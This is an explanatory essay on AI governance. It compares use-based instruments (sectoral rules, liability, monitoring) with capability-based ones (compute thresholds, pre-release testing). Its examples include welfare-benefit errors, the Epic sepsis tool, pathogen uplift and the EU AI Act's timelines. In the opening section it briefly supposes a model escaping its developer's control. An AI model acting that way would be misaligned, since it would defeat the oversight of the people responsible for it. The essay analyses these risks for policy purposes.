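# Which AI governance instruments reach which risks: harms that grow with use and dangers that arrive with capability

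## Two ways AI risk can grow, and where each instrument acts

AI governance is the set of laws, public programmes and company commitments that aim to limit the harm artificial intelligence does. Governments have several instruments. They can apply the rules of a sector such as medicine or welfare to AI, make developers and users pay for damage, or monitor systems in use and collect incident reports. They can attach duties to very large training runs, test models before release, or require a licence. They can also build resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand, limit and recover from harm.

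A *use-based instrument* acts on how, where or by whom AI is used, or on the resulting harm. A *capability-based instrument* acts on a model because of what it can do, or because of a proxy for that, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Which type works better depends a good deal on how the risk grows.

### Harm that grows with use, danger that arrives with a capability

An *adoption-scaled risk* is one whose expected harm rises roughly in step with how widely people use AI. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI system to decide N benefit claims, the system wrongly refuses a fraction p of them, and each wrong refusal does harm h to the claimant. The expected harm is N × p × h. With an error rate of 2 per cent (an invented figure), an office with 1,000 claims produces 20 wrong refusals, and a national system with a million claims produces 20,000. The relationship is only rough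 because p can change too. It falls when staff find and fix faults, but faults can be hard to find. The European Commission's guide to the EU's AI Act says that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it difficult to establish unfair treatment in, for example, an application for public benefits.

The risk of AI helping someone make a pathogen depends more on what the model can do than on how many people use it. A chatbot that gives wrong laboratory advice adds next to nothing to the danger of a biological attack, whether it has a thousand users or a billion. Once a model gives correct advice at the steps where amateurs fail, one determined user may be enough. A *capability-triggered risk* like this is near zero until a system can do a certain thing, and then one or a few users are enough to cause the harm. If the danger is that the model escapes its developer's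 control, the harm may not require any users outside the developer.

The risk of an attack grows with the number of people who have both access to the model and the wish to attack. If there are n such people, and each independently succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^n. While nq is small, this is about nq, which is linear in n, like the benefit errors. But n hardly changes when hospitals and insurers adopt AI, because people with a motive to attack look for a capable model themselves and don't wait for an employer to buy one. A new model can change q abruptly, though, and a single success could do so much harm that an nq of one in a thousand is already alarming.

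There is some evidence that the quality of the advice, one ingredient of q, has changed abruptly. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial in which novices used the language models of the time, and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. In the paper's example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, and a 2026 model got both right. Language models already help novices greatly with biology tasks done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

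Neither result amounts to a weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, and the definition above should be read the same way, because an attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out, materials, and a gap in the defences.

The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to a risk of this kind. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But when Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported in September 2026 on scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons, it described five cases, according to the physician Céline Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026).

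Many risks mix the two patterns, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that most real-world ones will combine several factors. For example, a model's new ability to find software flaws creates a risk, but the amount of damage depends on how many schools and hospitals run software with those flaws. Adoption can also produce effects that look like new capabilities. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these "diffusion effects". Its examples include monoculture, where so many organisations rely on one model that a subtle flaw in it turns up everywhere, and cascading failures among AI agents in linked systems such as financial markets. No test of a single model would reveal either. EU policy explicitly combines the two patterns. According to the Commission's guide, general-purpose models may carry systemic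 risk if they are "very capable or widely used".

The two labels describe parts of a risk better than whole risks. A rough test is to ask how much of the danger would remain if only ten people had access to the system, and how much would remain if everyone used a version two years less advanced.

### What slow diffusion does and does not buy

The distinction matters most for an influential view that AI is a "normal" technology. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be transformative, like electricity and the internet, but over decades. They distinguish invention (new methods), innovation (products built on those methods), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society), and argue that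 each stage has limits on its speed.

Their evidence is strongest in fields where mistakes can do serious harm. They surveyed about 50 applications of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in fields such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still used simple, decades-old statistics. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Outside such fields, use spreads faster but takes up little working time. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

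If harm comes mainly from deployment, as the essay holds, slow deployment leaves time for correction. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators added circuit breakers to the markets. The argument works well for the welfare office, where a system's faults can appear in one district before it reaches the whole country. But the extra time helps only if somebody notices what is going wrong. The essay's own counterexample is social media, where regulators acted late because harm is so hard to attribute to the product.

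The slow diffusion of AI is no reason to worry less about the pathogen, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not claim that it is. In May 2026, writing again for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their economics but rejected their optimism about safety. They said that they had been making two separate arguments. The one about jobs and growth rests on the speed of diffusion, while the one about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability and whether society can strengthen its defences in response. They noted that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt the technology.

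Either argument could fail while the other holds. Stable employment figures are evidence about diffusion, not about whether a new model helps a poisoner more than it helps a public-health laboratory. The balance between attack and defence has to be judged field by field, and the best evidence for optimism comes from software. Automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and although anyone could download them, defenders made them part of their routine. Even in software, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet attacks completely upset the balance for a time, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Society withstood that episode, but it is much less clear that it could withstand a comparable one in biology, where Kapoor and Narayanan rely on obstacles outside the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

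The time available to respond also differs. They say diffusion through organisations takes decades, but they put the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, at a few months at most. Whether a few months help depends on how long the relevant defence takes to build. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now state both that human and organisational change will set the pace of transformation and that highly capable models will stay widely available. They conclude that resilience must become central.

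### Three laws, and the stages of a model's life

Three laws will come up repeatedly.

- The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI, places duties on high-risk ones, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.
- California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of very large "frontier" models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain safety incidents, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explained in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).
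- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that align it with the Californian law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Not every one goes through all the stages below, and some go through two at once.

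| Stage | What happens | Instruments that can act here |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer runs the computation that produces the model | Compute thresholds; licences for training |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems use the model | Capability tests; risk reports to an authority; incident reporting |
| Limited release | Selected customers or outside testers get access | Independent testing; restrictions on access |
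| General release | Anyone can use the model through the developer's service | Tests and licences beforehand; monitoring and incident reporting afterwards |
| Open weights | Anyone can download the model's parameters | Tests and licences beforehand; afterwards mainly resilience and the liability of users |
| Spread through the economy | Organisations build the model into products and decisions | Sectoral rules; liability; monitoring and incident reporting; resilience |

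Capability-based instruments cluster in the upper rows and use-based ones at the bottom. This is because there are no uses to regulate during training, and the developer's training run is long over by the time a welfare office uses the model.

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, so a company can come under the law before its model is finished. But giving the model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment under the statute, which AGORA reproduces online as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The duty to publish a report on the model begins only with a wider release.

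Internal deployment deserves particular attention. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a system which misreads its instructions would fail in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. That protection depends on many cautious adopters, but in internal deployment the developer is the only adopter. SB 53 covers this stage by requiring developers with annual revenue above $500 million to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

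Goemans and colleagues show that a model can become more capable after training, which the table also leaves out. Users can give a model more computation while it works on a problem, build it into a system with tools and other models, or combine it with restricted data. One such technique made Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model with downloadable parameters, perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A capability-triggered risk can therefore begin after release, without a new training run that a compute threshold could cover or a new model to test. Goemans and colleagues still want tests before release, but they argue for also governing systems, companies, agents and cloud services.

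Resilience fits the table least well. It appears at the end because it takes effect last, but a government can start building it before anyone trains the model in question, since the work is done in hospitals, networks and laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* includes resilience among its pillars but states that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks".

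### Five questions to ask of each instrument

1. What triggers it? It may be a category of use, an injury, a quantity of computation or a test result. The wording can settle which kind of risk an instrument reaches. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by harm from "a single incident": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage to property. A hundred thousand wrong benefit decisions would not meet that definition, however much they cost in total.

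2. What can the people applying it observe? A welfare regulator can look at decisions and complaints. A tester can measure what a model does in a laboratory, but not who will later use it or what they will attach to it. Officials who receive a developer's risk summaries know what the developer chose to assess.

3. When does it act? Instruments act *ex ante*, before harm occurs, or *ex post*, after it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Waiting costs less where harm comes in small instalments that people can study.

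4. Whom does it bind? It could be the developer, the organisation that uses the system, or the person who misuses it. Kapoor and Narayanan object to restrictions on releases partly because the burden falls on companies and not on the malicious actors who do the harm. The practical difficulty runs the other way: a regulator can find a large developer, and may not find an attacker until afterwards.

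5. What can it still correct? *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends classifying each use partly by the reversibility of error, and benefits administration is one of the fields it names. An office can reopen a refused claim and pay the arrears, though not undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. It cannot call back parameters that strangers have already downloaded, and no authority can recall a pathogen once it is spreading.

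## When learning from harm works, and when it comes too late

The benefits office that reopens refused claims is learning from harm, as a lot of regulation does. People get hurt, somebody notices a pattern, and an authority orders a change. This policy works better when less harm happens before the change takes effect, and we can estimate that harm with a simple model.

### Harm before a correction

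Let U(t) be the number of users in month t, r the number of serious harms per user per month, and s the severity of each. The harm in that month is U(t) × r × s. The harm before correction is the sum of these monthly amounts over the time it takes to detect the problem and then respond.

This example uses invented numbers. A product has a million users, and that number doubles every three months. Each month it seriously harms one user in 100,000, so harm starts at ten cases a month. The regulator acts once it has 30 cases, then needs six months to investigate and get the product changed. If growth is smooth, the thirtieth case arrives after about 2.3 months. By the time the fix takes effect six months later, about 250 people have suffered serious harm, about 220 of them during those six months.

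That is a lot of injured people, but without intervention the total after two years would have been about 11,000. Learning from harm is a reasonable policy for a risk that grows with use because the correction protects many more people than are injured before it is made.

The total is sensitive to some assumptions more than others:

| Change to the example | Regulator has enough cases after | People harmed before the fix |
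|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 months | 250 |
| Users stay at one million | 3 months | 90 |
| Regulator acts on 15 cases | 1.3 months | 190 |
| Response takes three months | 2.3 months | 100 |
| Regulator hears of one case in ten | 9 months | 1,330 |

Halving the response time prevents more harm here than halving the evidence required, because the number of users keeps doubling while the regulator works. Poor reporting adds the most harm. The model assumes that people can trace the harm to the product and that the first fix works. The real total would therefore be higher for harm that is hard to attribute, such as harm from social media.

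Aviation limits the harm by keeping the early fleet small. An airliner type may make a hundred million flights or more over its life, while the flight tests before certification might supply about a thousand, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). No feasible test programme could justify confidence in the whole lifetime, so the authorities need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. If those months pass without failure, they become evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar scheme for driverless cars. The method depends on the worst early outcome being bearable. A crash in the first six months would be terrible, but the authorities could ground the other aircraft and find the fault.

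### When the first case is the catastrophe

In the model, a capability-triggered risk does not depend on the number of ordinary users. Suppose 20 able and willing attackers each have a 1 per cent chance of success in a given year (again, invented numbers). By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − q)^n, the chance that at least one succeeds in the first year is 18 per cent.

A regulator that waits for 30 cases will probably never see that many. Acting on the first case may prevent a second attack, but if the first starts an epidemic that kills a million people, it will account for nearly all the harm. Unless failed attempts or other precursors give some warning, the first event anyone observes may be the whole catastrophe.

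It may also take years to happen. With the same numbers, there is about a 55 per cent chance of three years passing without a success, even though the danger is present throughout.

The physician John Sotos used this type of model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). If E people or groups each have the means to end civilisation, and each uses it with probability P per year, the chance of surviving y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. As a stand-in for E, he counted the roughly 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calculates that if each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median survival time would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 such people, it would be 251 years.

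These are not forecasts, because nobody knows P, and someone who has published on genetic techniques is far from able to end civilisation. Sotos also assumes that the actors are independent and that E and P stay constant. But his formula helps show what policy can change. It multiplies E by P, so halving the number of capable actors lowers the risk as much as halving the average chance that one of them attacks. Better defences also help, because they reduce the number of actors whose attack would succeed.

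*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, somebody takes the step more often than is best, even if they all mean well. Suppose ten developers hold similar models, and each decides in good faith whether publishing the weights is safe. If the most optimistic developer decides it is, the weights of such a model become public even if the other nine decide against publishing.

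In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people are badly prepared for disasters that leave no room for a second try, because their attitudes to danger were shaped by trial and error, through repeated epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents. His later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes an imaginary history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use it even if they suffered greatly for it, and those few would be enough to put civilisation in danger. Bostrom adds that the more destructive a single event is, the harder it can be to cause and still threaten civilisation.

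The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming more destructive. He also warned that extreme cases make bad law. His first objection is strong for guns, bombs and computer hacking, which are common enough to show a trend if there is one. It is much weaker for engineered pandemics, because several would have to happen before a trend could appear.

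### How much a clean record shows

No AI release has caused a catastrophe so far, which gives some reassurance, and a simple calculation shows how much. Suppose each release independently causes a catastrophe with probability p. The chance of n releases in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this *rule of three*, if an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations.

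A hundred releases without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above roughly 3 per cent per release. At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next hundred releases would be about 95 per cent. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, developers would need 30,000 releases without one.

The rule gives an upper bound on the rate, not an estimate of it. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain that "95 per cent confidence" here means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound. Calculating that probability requires stating what one believed about the rate before seeing the record.

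Prior beliefs can greatly change the risk estimate drawn from a clean record. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 1.8 per cent on the risk, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If doctors had expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and had thought it 95 per cent likely that its risk was less than five times as high, the same 167 patients would bring that bound down to 0.11 per cent. Doctors could base their expectations on the old agent's record, but AI catastrophe has no comparable record, which is part of why people who see the same lack of catastrophes disagree so much about the risk.

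The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and alike. Zhao and colleagues note that for a driverless car this means a finished version driving in unchanging conditions, since a major software update or a move to another country can change the failure rate. Some of the old evidence may still count after such a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. Even with an assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter driving scenarios were worth only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less.

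In that example the car stayed the same and the new season was probably easier. A new AI model is a different system, and for a capability-triggered risk the question is whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Even a thousand harmless releases of 2025 models that recommended the wrong DNA fragments would have been weak evidence about the safety of a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that the estimate would apply to current systems and not the future ones people worry about. Better safeguards could make a newer model safer overall, but someone has to test whether they do.

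Successive releases aren't independent either. Different models may share a weakness in their safeguards, so one discovery can expose several at once. A release that has caused no harm so far may also cause harm later. If a developer publishes a model's weights, someone can still use them in an attack years afterward.

### Irreversible steps and the value of waiting

Bostrom writes that "we can invent but we cannot un-invent". Economists have a method for valuing the delay of an irreversible step, which goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) presents a version with two periods, in which the owner of a tract of land can develop it permanently now or keep it as it is and decide later. The owner doesn't yet know how valuable the land will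 be in its natural state, but will know by the second period.

The same reasoning applies to publishing a model's weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing now brings 5 units of benefit in the first year. After that, there is a 90 per cent chance that the model turns out to be harmless and the published weights bring 20 more units of benefit, and a 10 per cent chance that it turns out to help attackers and they do 100 units of harm. The expected later value is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 units.

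- If the developer publishes now, the expected total is 5 + 8 = 13.
- If the developer waits a year and learns nothing, the best expected total is 8, so publishing now is better.
- If the developer waits a year and finds out which kind of model it is, it publishes only the harmless kind. The expected total is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so waiting is better.

The difference between the last two totals, 10 units, is the *option value*. Fisher shows that it cannot be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who must choose beforehand. The net gain from waiting is 5 units here, because the developer also gives up the first year's benefit. Traeger (2014) distinguishes the option value from this net gain in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*.

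Delay has option value only if people learn something in the meantime, so a delay in which nobody tests the model has none. The land model also assumes that knowledge arrives whether or not the owner builds, but some faults in AI show up only in use. Releasing a model through the developer's own servers can get around this, because the developer learns from real users and can still withdraw the model. That works only if the early harm is bearable, as with the small aircraft fleet.

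Caution can also have irreversible effects. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its work on cost-benefit analysis that policy costs may be impossible to recover, as when firms have to buy equipment that has only one use. A patient may also die while a model that could have helped is under review.

### Can risk probabilities justify precaution?

The delay model shows that a rule that takes effect only after an injury can't prevent a catastrophe that comes with the first injury. It doesn't establish how likely the catastrophe is, or how much a society should give up to avoid it. In the publication example, waiting loses 5 units, and the loss is 100 units if the AI model helps attackers. Waiting is therefore better if the probability that the AI model helps attackers is above 5 per cent, and someone has to judge whether it is.

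Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can estimate the probability of the most extreme risk well enough to justify restrictions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they consider three ways of arriving at a probability. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no such *reference class* of past events. Astronomers can use physics to calculate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a forecasting tournament held in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median experienced forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The upper-quartile expert's estimate was at least a hundred times the lower-quartile forecaster's.

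A forecaster's good track record doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 per cent chance of the first scoring better. The difficulty is the same as with the hundred clean releases, because rare events provide very little data.

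Their conclusion is partly political. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that acting before harm occurs suits AI poorly because its risks are so hard to identify before deployment. Precaution does restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened and may never happen, and those people are entitled to reasons.

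Narayanan and Kapoor concede, however, that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. A reader's comment under the newsletter essay points out another weakness. The essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident about this. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended forecasts, partly because they let people track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is a fair point about progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, but being right about progress doesn't give a forecaster a track record on catastrophe.

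Without a reliable probability, a precaution that gives up a lot is much harder to justify than one that gives up little. If waiting means giving up 5 units of benefit to avoid a possible loss of 100, the break-even probability is 5 per cent, and a disagreement as wide as the one in the tournament can easily put people on both sides of it. If a short delay for testing gives up a tenth of a unit, the break-even probability falls to 0.1 per cent, and many people who disagree about the risk could still agree on the delay. The argument can be pushed too far, because a large enough imagined loss would justify almost any restriction at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence makes belief rational because the stakes are infinite. A precaution therefore has to give up little relative to a loss that its supporters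 can describe and defend, and the extra time has to be used to learn something.

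## Sectoral rules: regulating AI where it is used

When an AI system that decides benefits claims is faulty, claimants lose money they are owed, but somebody can check how well it decides claims before an office relies on it. Sectoral rules make that check a legal duty. The law lists a use as high-risk, the company behind the system must show that it is safe for that use, and a regulator supervises the system and can order it off the market.

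### How the EU regulates a high-risk use

The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, a list of specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Under essential services, for example, the list in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, which reproduces the amended text, includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, and prioritising emergency calls. The second way covers AI that is itself a product under EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product, as it does for medical devices.

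Both routes depend on the system's *intended purpose*. *Article 6* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as the use that the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A program for ranking job applicants is therefore high-risk, but a program for writing birthday poems with the same underlying model is not.

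Suppose a company wants to sell a welfare office a system for deciding claims. The company has to manage the system's risks, use data of adequate quality, document how the system meets the requirements, and plan how to monitor it after the sale. It also has to show that the system meets those requirements by completing a *conformity assessment*. For most uses on the list, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. The welfare office must assess the system's effect on claimants' fundamental rights. National authorities supervise most systems, but the Commission's AI Office supervises many whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, impose fines, and withdraw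 or recall the system.

Medical devices have an older and stricter regime. The manufacturer states what a device is for, and that purpose largely determines its risk class. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, called a *notified body*, examines the evidence and issues a certificate that it can later suspend or withdraw. If the device contains AI, the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. The certificate covers only the stated purpose, so a manufacturer whose software is certified to find fractures on X-rays needs new evidence before selling it to find tumours.

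### When the duties begin

Most of the AI Act's high-risk regime does not apply yet. The duties for listed uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments in November 2025, and the final regulation, which delayed these duties, came into force on 27 July 2026. Its stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

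| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| New bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

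A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by the 2030 deadline. A welfare office that installs a system in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply. A national system that handled a million claims a year with the 2 per cent error rate imagined earlier would wrongly refuse more than 50,000 claims in that time. Data protection and other laws apply in the meantime.

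### The sepsis tool

The Epic sepsis tool shows why regulators should want evidence from the places where AI is used. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The tool, released in 2018, estimates each patient's risk from hospital records. Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

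Researchers often measure such a model by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUROC of 0.65.

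The best-known outside test, a 2021 University of Michigan study, reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reported that the tool missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already spotted many of the cases that the tool caught. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified just 183 whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

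One reason is that the model used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the model was partly predicting what doctors already thought. When a follow-up study gave the model only data from before any treatment or test, its accuracy was no better than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

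Epic disputed the 2021 findings and said that a higher alert threshold would suit clinicians better, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said in Medical Xpress' *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021) that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis using billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

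In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same systems. That is a real improvement, and the new version's scores agree well with Epic's own figures.

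The four systems still differed a lot. To catch 60 per cent of cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. Swapping thresholds would have meant more missed patients at Michigan and more false alarms at Emory. Even at the right local settings, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. The score also depends on how it is calculated. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, put the new version's score at 0.86 counting each patient once, but at 0.62 counting every prediction.

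In the earlier formula for adoption-scaled harm, N × p × h, the error rate p therefore depends on where the software is used, so a rate measured in one hospital can't be applied to every patient in the country. A rule for a particular use can require evidence from the kind of place where people will use the system, which a general test of the model can't provide.

A check before sale might not have caught the problem, because an assessor who saw only Epic's internal validation might well have approved the first version. The power to withdraw a product could have made more difference, because publishing the fault did not remove the tool from use. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

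### Are sectors the right categories?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that listing insurance, benefits or hiring as "high-risk" may be a category error, because risk may vary far more among the tasks within a field than between fields. A benefits office might use AI to refuse claims, which can ruin someone, or to turn scanned forms into text, which is fairly harmless. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to create tasks that nobody has thought of yet, and whose risk may be misjudged under existing categories.

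The objection is right about sectors, but Annex III of the AI Act mostly lists tasks. It includes credit scoring, for instance, and explicitly excludes the detection of financial fraud. A system for a listed use can also fall outside the high-risk category if it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment, provided it poses no significant risk and does not profile people. Software that reads scanned benefit forms would probably qualify for this exemption. The 2026 amendments apply similar reasoning to products. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

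A weakness of these exemptions is that the provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It has to register the system and document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. But if it misjudges the risk, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone complains.

The list can also omit a risky task. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law. A similar chatbot in Europe would probably fall outside Annex III, because it gives advice and doesn't decide anyone's entitlement.

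The Commission may add a use to Annex III if it is at least as risky as the uses already listed. It must consider, among other things, how widely people use the system, what harm it has already caused and how easily the outcome can be reversed. These are sensible criteria for risks that grow with use. The European Parliament and the Council of member states normally have three months to object to an addition. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so a ninth would need new legislation.

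New legislation is slower. The 2026 amendments took almost eight months from proposal to adoption, and the new bans began to apply nearly five months later. Such a delay is harmful but tolerable when people are wrongly refused benefits, but for a dangerous capability it exceeds the adaptation buffer of a few months.

### Why a dangerous capability slips past

A faster procedure would not solve the main problem with capability-triggered risk, which is that an attacker would not apply for approval. Annex III has no entry for helping someone make a pathogen, and adding one would not change this. Someone planning an attack alone at home may not count as a "deployer" under the Act, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Criminal law still applies to that person, but the police can enforce it only after finding them.

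Sectoral rules cover only some of the ways a developer uses its own models internally. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a provider's own use, so an AI company that ranked its job applicants with its own model could be operating a high-risk system. But if its engineers use the same model to write code or help train its successor, that use doesn't fit any entry on the Act's high-risk list, and no sector regulator is responsible for it.

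General-purpose models are hard to fit into the scheme because they have no single intended purpose to assess. The Act therefore moves responsibility along the supply chain. A bank that turns a general-purpose system into a credit scorer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original developer must give it documentation, information about known failures, and technical access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

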